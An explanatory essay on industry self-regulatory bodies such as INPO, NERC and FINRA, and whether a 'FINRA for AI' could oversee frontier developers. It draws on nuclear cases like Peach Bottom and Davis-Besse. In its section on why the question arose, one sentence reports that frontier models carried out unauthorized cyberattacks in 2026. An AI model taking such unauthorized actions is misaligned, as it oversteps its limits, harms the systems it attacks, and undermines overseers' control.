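# Industry self-regulatory organizations such as INPO, NERC and FINRA as models for frontier AI

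## What an industry self-regulatory organization is, and why one is proposed for AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members and checks or enforces them. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). US nuclear plant operators have had the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid, and chemical makers, offshore oil companies and horse racing have similar bodies or programs. Several of these followed a disaster. In 2026, officials, lawyers and some AI companies proposed a similar body for the companies building the most capable AI systems, usually calling it "a FINRA for AI".

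The "self" in self-regulatory organization (SRO) refers to the industry, so a company that writes a strict safety policy and follows it has not created an SRO. Several firms have to accept rules that none of them controls alone. Some SROs work under a supervising agency, a government body that can approve, change or override their rules and decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC, and the Federal Trade Commission supervises the SRO for horse racing. INPO has no supervising agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) names three key features of a supervised SRO: mandatory membership, industry funding, and an agency with authority to direct or veto what the SRO does. Much of the debate about an SRO for AI is over how many of these features it would have.

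### From a code of conduct to rules with the force of law

For each body, it helps to ask who writes the rules, who checks that firms follow them, who punishes firms that do not, and who can overrule the result.

| | Trade association's code (Responsible Care, chemicals, in its first decade) | INPO (nuclear power) | NERC (electric grid) | FINRA (securities brokers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The association | INPO | NERC, with drafting teams from the industry | FINRA |
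| Who checks | Each firm checks itself | INPO teams that include staff of other plants | NERC and its regional bodies | FINRA's examiners |
| Who punishes | In practice, nobody | No power to fine; pressure from other chief executives and from the industry's insurer | NERC and its regional bodies, with fines | FINRA, with fines, suspensions and permanent bars |
| Who can overrule | Nobody | Nobody, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its own separate rules | FERC, then the federal courts | The SEC, then the federal courts |

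Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association began in 1989, is a voluntary code. Members promised to follow environmental and safety practices that went beyond the law, but a company could leave the association and keep making chemicals.

INPO added inspection. Its main tool is peer evaluation, in which a team that includes staff from other companies in the industry examines a plant. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that once a year, in a closed session, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of performers from best to worst. No statute requires anyone to act on that ranking. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has doubted that other industries could copy the institute. His 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, is subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?"

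With NERC and FINRA, the rules become law. Members must obey them, the SRO enforces them directly, and a firm that objects can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Firms also can no longer easily avoid the rules by leaving. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that FINRA bars loses its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees supply a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's.

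The two supervising agencies have different powers, though. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an SRO it oversees. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter, but Thomas writes that it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor. An agency with only FERC's powers would depend on the private body to draft good standards.

An old argument for industry self-regulation is that an industry body may be able to inspect a larger share of firms than a government agency. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite compared the SEC with the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. The association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association, which it was responsible for covering, in 1969. These figures count inspections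 in different years and don't show which inspector found more problems. Braithwaite also thought that a company's own inspectors often know more and see more than the government's, and gave examples from drug factories. But he did not conclude that industry should be left to regulate itself, because firms may be better able to do so without being more willing. He called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation.

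### Why firms shirk, and why they sometimes police each other

Economists have studied this unwillingness at length as a problem of free riding, in which a firm benefits from the others' safety efforts without making its own. Suppose that ten firms share a reputation, and that a certain precaution costs a firm 3 and lowers the expected losses of each of the ten, itself included, by 1. If all ten take the precaution, each gains 10 and spends 3, which leaves 7. If one firm skips it, that firm gains 9 and spends nothing, so it is better off by 2. Every other firm has the same incentive, and if they all skip, they all end with 0. An industry body can remove the incentive by imposing a penalty worth more than 2, whether a fine, a higher insurance premium or embarrassment in front of rivals. Real programs face this problem. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining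 Industry Self-Regulation*, notes that free riding may drive firms out of such institutions and eventually cause the institutions to collapse, and then asks how some of them last anyway.

Shared fate is the condition in which one firm's accident harms all the others. After an accident, a legislature may tighten the rules for every firm, the public may stop trusting the whole industry, and insurers may raise every premium. People in the nuclear industry describe this with the phrase "hostages of each other", from the title of Rees's book about the years after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other*. Shared fate gives firms a reason to care how their neighbors behave, which is the motive for founding an SRO. It also gives them a reason to free ride, because each firm benefits from the others' care. In the example above, shared fate is the 1 that each firm gains from another firm's precaution.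 Which effect is stronger depends on whether firms can see what the others do and penalize careless ones.

Braithwaite's own remedy was enforced self-regulation, in which firms write and apply their own rules and the state enforces them or steps in if they fail. Under his 1982 scheme, the government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and an agency approves them or sends them back as too lax. An independent group inside the company does most of the inspecting, and government inspectors mainly watch that group. The law punishes breaches of the company's rules. The scheme works firm by firm and needs no industry body. The SEC and FINRA divide the labor in a similar way, but for a whole industry.

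Political scientists use the term shadow of hierarchy for the effect that a credible threat of government action has on how seriously firms regulate themselves. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements by industries in Europe and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to sign up. Once the agreement had headed off the law, the threat weakened, and firms carried out their promises under much less pressure. A threat can therefore explain why a self-regulatory body exists without explaining whether it is effective. A credible threat does not always produce an agreement, either. Meyer, writing about self-regulation in intermodal transport (freight that moves between ship, rail and road), describes a case in which firms found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, but the predicted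 result did not appear.

### Why the question has come up for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The American companies most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The group's boundary is less clear, and an SRO would need a precise one to determine who must follow its rules. Thomas would for now include any entity with a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a level he says only a handful of models on the market reach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under either definition, an SRO would have far fewer members than FINRA, and Thomas guesses there would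 be a dozen.

Frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in 2026, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) links those attacks to growing fears that people could lose control of AI. In late September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. By then, two plans for a "FINRA for AI" were in circulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop one for a regulator that would report to the SEC, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic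 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The two plans differ in the last row of the table. Whatever its founders call it, a body without a supervising agency is legally closer to INPO than to FINRA.

One argument for an SRO in AI is that competition discourages caution. Thomas argued in April 2026 that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next one, and that holding every developer to the same standard would remove this disadvantage. Another argument is that regulators would struggle to get the knowledge they need. Much of the relevant information about training methods and safety tests is secret or known only to the companies' staff, and people who could make sense of it are expensive. Thomas takes about $1 million a year as the benchmark for a good AI engineer. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas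 School of Law likewise holds that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging the companies' remedies, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

These arguments do not support an SRO equally. The argument about competition supports only common rules that bind every developer. A government agency could write those rules, while a voluntary body cannot promise to bind everyone. The argument about knowledge, pay and speed does favor a private body, but Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire, the same industry funding and a faster procedure. He expects that it will not, because it never has. Readers who think this Congress or the next might act differently have less reason to want an SRO. Steele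 (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from finance, the industry that most of the proposals take as their model. He would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and keep public oversight in charge.

Older industries offer some evidence on this dispute because they have had self-regulatory organizations for decades, under very different conditions. Whether any of these organizations is a good model for frontier AI depends on six of its features.

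1. What threat stood behind the body? It may have been a regulator, a bill before Congress, a wave of lawsuits or an insurer. It also matters whether the threat was still there ten years later.
2. Could the body exclude a firm? Expulsion from a club costs little if the firm can carry on as before. It costs everything if membership is a condition of doing business, and there are useful positions in between, such as the loss of insurance.
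3. What could it measure? To compare its members a body needs performance indicators, meaning numbers with the same definition at every firm. The count of unplanned reactor shutdowns is one. Without them an inspector has only an opinion, which the firm under inspection can dispute.
4. Did the members share a fate, and did they know it before the accident or only after?
5. Did they compete with each other? An inspector from a rival firm may learn trade secrets and may profit from a harsh verdict. Large firms may like rules that small ones cannot afford. And when competitors agree on anything, antitrust law takes an interest.
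6. Who stayed outside? An outsider is a firm or developer that the SRO's rules do not bind. This is a different thing from a free rider: a member can shirk, and an outsider can be scrupulously careful. But if the public does not tell the two groups apart, an outsider's accident will cost the members as much as one of their own, and they will have had no say in preventing it.

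## The nuclear operators' institute (INPO) after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island lost cooling water and part of its core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. According to INPO's *Our history*, the industry formally established the institute that December in response to the commission's recommendations.

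The utilities decided to create INPO before the commission that investigated the accident issued its final report. In a transcript on file at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, one of INPO's leaders recalls that many in the industry came to see the need for such a body in April and May 1979. An NRC letter cites a June 28 press release about the planned institute, and Reliabilityweb dates its incorporation to before the final report. The investigating commission did help define INPO's work, which was to set and check standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures. These standards concern how a plant is run more than how it is designed.

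Companies that had not had an accident wanted this because every reactor runs on a government license, and a regulator or a Congress that lost faith in operators could stop all of them at once. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for drilling, wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, calls the system that grew out of this fear communitarian regulation, in which an industry holds its members to shared standards through professional and social pressure, without legal penalties of its own.

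### From the plant visit to the letter to the board

Pate, INPO's president in the 1980s, described its early work as four programs: evaluation, training and accreditation, the sharing of operating experience, and assistance to plants.

INPO's core work is evaluating nuclear plants. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. A team of INPO staff and peers compares what it sees with written performance objectives. One objective from 1985 was that managers should monitor and assess station activities to improve performance. Under each objective, the evaluators write a finding, a recommendation and examples, and note whether the last evaluation found the same thing. The team then presents its results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting.

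INPO also gives the plant an overall grade. In the mid-1980s the scale ran from 1, the best, to 5, which INPO called "marginal". A later account by the electrical workers' union, IBEW, lists four grades and describes how the Arkansas Nuclear One plant climbed from a 3 to a 1 in two years. After a poor grade, INPO schedules the next evaluation early and sends a small team in the meantime to check progress.

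INPO keeps the grades confidential, but other chief executives learn about them. The annual ranking gives a utility's chief executive a reason to care about a grade that customers and shareholders never see. The chief executives still meet every year. In November 2025 the NRC's chairman spoke with an INPO executive at their conference (Nuclear News, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

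Besides evaluating plants, INPO accredits their training programs and runs an event-reporting network called SEE-IN. Through SEE-IN, it collects accounts of malfunctions and mistakes, analyzes them and sends the lessons to every member, so that operators at one plant can learn from a stuck valve at another. These reports depend on frank comments from plant workers, and INPO shares them on the condition that nobody passes them on without its consent.

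When all this fails to persuade a chief executive, INPO can appeal directly to the company's board of directors, as it did at Peach Bottom.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. INPO's dealings with the company are unusually well documented because the company forwarded a confidential INPO letter to the NRC, with a covering letter by Austin (1988), one of its senior executives. The INPO letter, from Pate to a committee of the company's board, is a chronology of 31 events with attachments. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had seen the trouble coming, but the attachments date from the time of the warnings.

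INPO first warned the company in December 1984, when its fourth evaluation of the plant found clear evidence of declining performance and the team told the chief executive and the chief operating officer. INPO also gave the company six blunter observations that it left out of the formal report. It told the company that managers and supervisors were widely unwilling to confront or correct poor work, and that plant managers suspected headquarters would overrule them if they enforced high standards.

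Because of these worries, INPO came back a year later, earlier than normal. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards of performance at the station were "unacceptably low", and INPO graded the plant 5. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, counts 431 shortfalls in that evaluation, 141 of them involving personnel performance, and mentions workers reading unauthorized material. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate wrote again about their attitude. In April, after a control-rod error at the plant, he met privately with the two top executives. Similar errors had happened elsewhere, and the company had not trained its operators on them.

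The NRC was giving much the same warning. Its periodic assessment of the plant, issued in June 1986, described "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency" and defensive management. The agency's top staff official then wrote to Everett, and in November its chairman met him privately. That month INPO reported the results of another evaluation and raised the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

On March 31, 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warning, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO nor the NRC had discovered this. Late in 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to stand watch with the operators and improve their professionalism. The engineers first complained to the company's management, got nowhere, and then went to the NRC. The company's interviews later turned up accounts of video games, rubber-band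 fights and paper-ball fights, and an allegation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. Pate wrote that conditions before the shutdown had been worse than management had told INPO. The engineers were present on ordinary shifts, whereas an evaluation team sees a plant only briefly, when everyone knows it is there.

The order took away the company's revenue from the plant and made the plant's return depend on the NRC's consent. It added no information about the plant's management, which INPO had described accurately in 1984. Government warnings alone had not been enough either, since the company had responded little better to the NRC's than to INPO's. After the order the company became more receptive, though slowly. Everett asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. In August 1987 Pate briefed a committee of the board, the first contact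 with the board in his chronology. In September the company told the NRC's commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters. The commissioners did not accept this, and within a month the company announced a reorganization.

INPO was harder to satisfy than the NRC in one respect. Pate had told the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might well win the NRC's approval to restart, but that the improvements would not last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. When INPO told the company in October what it had found on its latest visits, Everett asked, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized. By then INPO had returned the plant's rating to 5. Pate also objected to the many new monitors and review groups in the company's plans, some of which he thought were there to please the NRC. He feared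 they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge.

The episode also showed how little power INPO had to compel cooperation. The company refused INPO's request to see its files on the sleeping operators. After Pate insisted that a safety organization had an inherent right to know the facts, the chief operating officer let one INPO manager read the files at headquarters.

In a letter dated January 11, 1988, Pate told the chairman of the board's committee that management had had "more than ample warning", and that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He recommended bringing in enough senior people from outside to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to the plant's co-owners, the NRC's leadership and the industry's mutual insurer, which already received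 INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of coverage. INPO chose to give up some of its confidentiality only after the plant had been closed for nine months.

In his covering letter, Austin replied that the company had not ignored its critics. It had started one improvement program in 1985 and a broader one after meeting the NRC in August 1986, and it had put the manager of its better-rated Limerick plant in charge of both sites. He thought Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues, and he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management for the failure of these efforts. By then the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organization. The NRC later imposed civil penalties on the company and some individual employees, and defended the decision in a letter to a Pennsylvania utility commissioner (NRC 1988).

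Rees credits the NRC with much of INPO's success, because a utility that resisted its peers knew that the government stood behind them. Peach Bottom supports this reading but also suggests a limit to it, because the company resisted INPO for more than two years despite the threat of government action, and the threat became effective once the NRC carried it out.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Higher output does not prove greater safety, but the two are connected because a plant that breaks down less often puts less strain on its safety equipment. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) uses the risk of unplanned outages as a safety-related measure because most of them begin with a scram, a sudden emergency shutdown. It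 found that this risk fell after Three Mile Island.

INPO's share of the credit is much harder to determine. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that modeled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare against, and any estimate of its effect depends on assumptions about the many other things that changed at the same time.

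The most obvious rival explanation is the NRC, which regulated plants more intensively after the accident. State utility commissions also became less willing to let companies pass their operating costs on to customers. Because INPO and tighter regulation arrived almost together and pushed in the same direction, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

Reactor ownership also became concentrated in fewer companies. A company with several plants can move its best managers and procedures from one to another, as Philadelphia Electric did when it sent Limerick's manager to Peach Bottom. From about 2000, many plants began to sell their power at market prices, so they earned nothing on days when they were not running. Under the older system, a state commission set a utility's prices to cover its costs, which reduced the financial loss from a shutdown.

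*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested how safety changed when about half of American reactors went from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and generation increased. Her summary for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses to workers, but notes that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

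Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the result for emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems with data and method, they found a much smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

Even if Hausman is right, her result does little to weaken the case for INPO. Both the plants that were sold and those that were not belonged to INPO, so she measured what the market added to whatever INPO and the NRC were already doing. The sales also came too late to explain the improvement that David and his colleagues had reported in 1996. The NRC's work remains the main alternative explanation, and Peach Bottom suggests that its effects may not be separable from INPO's even in principle.

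INPO's job was easier because much of what it asked for on safety grounds also kept plants running, which saved members money and gave them less reason to free ride. Jeff Place, the institute's executive vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million.

### Davis-Besse

Production and safety goals can conflict. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, owned by the utility FirstEnergy, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, was still holding in the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear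 plant since Three Mile Island.

The NRC had missed it. A member of Congress pointed out at a later U.S. House hearing that the agency's inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance "green", meaning that it fully met objectives. In late 2001 the agency had started preparing an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the plant run until mid-February after FirstEnergy supplied more information.

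The NRC's internal review, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, concluded that the damage was preventable. Its account suggests that sharing information is not enough. Plants had reported corrosion from leaks of this kind for over 30 years. In 1993 an association of plants with the same reactor design had written a safety evaluation predicting that a leaking nozzle could corrode the vessel head. One Davis-Besse engineer told the task force that he had never read it, and the association did not check whether its members acted on their commitments. At least 11 times, FirstEnergy postponed a modification that would have let workers inspect and clean the vessel head properly. In 1998 boric acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve at the plant and most of another. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons to an industry workshop in May 2001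 and ended with the wish "May your boric acid always be white!" By then the plant's staff had already seen red and brown deposits, a sign of rusting steel, on the reactor vessel.

The task force blamed the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry for failing to review and follow up on operating experience. The utilities had founded INPO partly to circulate such experience. In a confidential report, INPO gave its members a frank but late warning that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a broader problem in the industry (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). Somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times* in November 2002.

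David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, told Schaefer that a shortage of NRC resources was part of the cause. Inspectors had concentrated on plants with known problems and given Davis-Besse little attention. This is an argument for more government inspection, and also for a second inspector that looks at every plant on a fixed schedule, which INPO was already supposed to be. The NRC's error is on the public record, where Congress could question it. INPO does not publish its grades, so nobody outside the industry can examine its performance in the same way, including how it graded Davis-Besse before 2002.

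### The fight over INPO's reports

INPO began sharing its event reports with the NRC in 1982. Two years later the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked the agency for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

The case lasted eight years and divided the judges on a question that any safety body of this kind will face. The NRC's defenders argued that plant workers talk candidly to INPO because their comments will stay private, and that if the reports became public, workers would say less and both INPO and the NRC would learn less. The group's best answer was that the NRC didn't need INPO's goodwill, because it had the legal power to demand the reports from the plants. In 1987 a panel of the appeals court accepted that the agency had this power, and sent the case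 back for evidence on whether reports obtained by demand would be less useful. In 1991 another panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit then held, by seven votes to four, that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if its provider would not customarily release it to the public. The NRC therefore no longer had to show that publication would do harm. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Justice Department's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993).

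The dispute concerned INPO's event reports, not the grades it gives to plants. The case for secrecy is stronger for the reports, since a technician who admits a mistake may fear for his job, and other plants learn the lesson whether or not the report is public. A chief executive does not need the same protection from a bad grade, and Peach Bottom's neighbors had an obvious interest in knowing that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in their lowest category. INPO would reply that companies would argue over every finding if they expected to see their grades in the newspaper. That is plausible, although Philadelphia Electric resisted the findings for years while they were secret.

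### INPO and the NRC today

Membership in INPO remains voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member, over 20 in all according to INPO's *Member services*. The NRC relies on the institute more than it did in the 1980s. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO, which is the closest the institute comes to having official power. In April 2026, Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, described INPO's evaluations as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC is cutting back its oversight, including plant inspections, at the direction of the White House, and Nieh justifies this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

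If the NRC does less because INPO does so much, INPO may find its members harder to persuade. INPO built the industry's safety culture while it had the backing of a strong NRC. At Peach Bottom, INPO's judgment was sound, but it took an NRC order to close the plant.

INPO is also trying to recruit newcomers to the industry. Dozens of companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build new kinds of reactors, and the Department of Energy runs a pilot program for some of them. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in that program, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, which had 11 members. INPO said it had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with five others. It has also invited newcomers onto an advisory committee, where they can influence how it adapts to reactors that differ from the large conventional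 ones it is used to. Place makes the same argument to them that INPO's founders made in 1979, that an accident at one company's plant can hurt the whole industry. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany gave up nuclear power and an expected American revival stalled, although neither country's plants had failed.

Morris thinks startups see INPO as more red tape because they have never run a reactor and have not seen what the institute does for reliability. Insurers may change the startups' minds, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Oklo, a reactor company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, hopes to join the supplier program. Aalo Atomics has put off the decision. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the company, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create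 for very small commercial reactors.

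## How nuclear plants agreed on safety measures, and what AI firms could measure

In May 1980, at INPO's first workshop for utility chief executives, Pat Haggerty told them that in their place he would not be satisfied without an "adequate, quantitative measure" of the progress of the industry and of each utility in it. Haggerty had served on the commission that investigated Three Mile Island and was one of INPO's advisers. The American industry took five years to agree on such measures, and operators in other countries took four more. Pate, INPO's president, told this history in a letter asking the NRC to stop using the numbers as it did. Taylor (1989) sent the letter to the agency's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

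At first, utilities chose their own indicators. By 1983 most had some, using an INPO guide as a starting point. In 1984 INPO issued a report with 45 measures, and early the next year it began working with three groups (utility staff, executives of the reactor manufacturers, and independent experts) to agree on a short list. In July 1985 it proposed a uniform set to the chief executives, and the following month it asked every operating plant to start sending data each quarter. INPO deliberately let utilities set their own goals for 1990.

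A dispute in 1984 shows why the definitions mattered. An NRC official told an advisory committee that scrams had risen from an average of 5.5 per plant in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983. INPO had just reported a decline. The NRC's 1983 figure came from daily telephone reports. INPO concluded that it included manual shutdowns, scrams during start-up tests and other events that the earlier average left out. Once INPO removed these, the two sources agreed.

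The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, extended the system to other countries. INPO and a European utility association drafted ten common indicators, which WANO's governing board adopted as its first draft in May 1989. WANO set up its indicator program in the early 1990s (WANO 2019), and by the mid-1990s utilities worldwide were reporting ten major indicators to it (IAEA 1995).

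The ten indicators covered electricity output, unplanned losses of output, emergency reactor shutdowns (scrams), the readiness of safety systems, thermal efficiency, fuel leaks, workers' radiation exposure, radioactive waste, water chemistry and workplace accidents. Several of them reflect cost as much as safety, which made agreement easier. In 1988 INPO told chief executives that gains in three of them were saving the industry an estimated $900 million a year.

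### Three indicators for one plant

In a year of 8,760 hours, an imaginary 1,000-megawatt reactor shuts down for 720 hours of planned refueling. It also has two unplanned shutdowns totaling 120 hours. The protection system stops the reactor automatically in one, and an operator sees a problem and stops it by hand in the other. The plant's 1,000 workers each work 2,000 hours, and two of them have accidents that keep them off work.

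**Unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours.** A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, so critical hours are roughly the hours it is running. *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*, a form from the Canadian regulator, CNSC, gives the rate as the number of unplanned automatic scrams times 7,000, divided by critical hours. This reactor had one such scram in 7,920 critical hours, so its rate is 1 × 7,000 ÷ 7,920, or 0.88. The 7,000 represents a year of running at about 80 percent availability. Dividing by critical hours keeps a plant from looking good because it was closed for most of the year.

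**Unit capability factor** is the share of its maximum output that the plant was able to produce. The formula in CNSC's *Unit Capability Factor* subtracts planned and unplanned losses from the maximum, then divides by the maximum. For this plant, the factor is (8,760 − 720 − 120) ÷ 8,760, or 90.4 percent.

The **industrial safety accident rate** is the number of accidents that cause death, lost time or restricted work per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Two accidents in 2 million hours give a rate of 0.2.

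Each plant collects its own data and sends them to INPO, and to WANO if it is abroad. American plants also report a separate set to the NRC every quarter, using INPO's data-entry software. NRC inspectors regularly check these submissions, and the agency posts the results plant by plant in its *PI Summary*.

The NRC would give the imaginary reactor a scram rate of 1.77, twice INPO's figure, because it also counts manual scrams. It increases its oversight when the rate passes 3. The *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, maintains with the NRC, has many pages on what counts. For example, it excludes a shutdown ahead of a tornado. Rates based on fewer than 2,400 critical hours aren't published, because so few hours can make a plant look far worse than it is. Industry and NRC staff settle disputed cases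 together, and their answers become part of the manual. One ruling covered warning sirens that the Fort Calhoun plant had switched off because of a flood.

So an agreed number needs an institution that keeps interpreting it. It also needs time, because one year's figures for a single reactor are weak evidence of whether it is well run. A reactor that averages one automatic scram a year will have none in about 37 percent of years by chance alone, and one that averages two will have none in about 14 percent.

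### Whether peer pressure depends on the numbers

The argument for common measures is that peer pressure depends on comparison. A chief executive who hears that his plant is poor can answer that it is older or that the inspectors were unfair, but a scram rate three times the median is harder to dispute. Common measures also let a board see whether the company is improving and give an insurer a basis for setting premiums. Pate similarly described the indicators as a way to spur "healthy competition" among utilities.

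The strongest version of this argument does not fit INPO's history. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom in 1984, before the uniform set of indicators existed. The ranking that embarrassed chief executives came from grades based mainly on expert evaluators' judgment of what they saw at the plants. In 1986 INPO wrote that it learned far more from a visit than from the numbers. Pate later told the NRC that indicators could lag a plant's real condition by months or even years, and that INPO relied primarily on visits by experienced evaluators.

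The indicators still made it possible, as judgment did not, to track a plant between visits and to record a change that the whole industry could see. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the median number of automatic scrams per plant fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero in 2000. A body that judges well can do without common indicators for some years, but outsiders need them more because they have to decide whether the body judges well.

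### How a good indicator goes wrong

Pate wrote mainly to warn the NRC that if inspectors treated every scram as a failure, an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor that ought to be shut down. The scram count would then fall even though the danger had grown. For this reason INPO did not publish counts of manual scrams. Pate noted that operators had been slow to shut down reactors in several events since early 1988, though he conceded that nobody could attribute the delays directly to NRC pressure. He compared the agency's approach to that of an aviation regulator that presses pilots to fly on schedule.

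Pate described a plant that an NRC regional office had pressed to reduce its backlog of repair orders. Staff became reluctant to file new ones, and an INPO team then found that an unusually large share of the defects it identified were missing from the plant's records. He also warned that scoring plants by the equipment failures they reported would penalize those that reported most conscientiously.

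INPO had an institutional interest, since it wanted to keep the indicators as a management tool and keep the NRC away from them. The NRC's staff answered that INPO's examples did not show widespread misuse, but agreed to reissue and clarify their guidance. Both positions are reasonable, but INPO's remedy would have left interpretation of the indicators to the people with the most reason to read them favorably.

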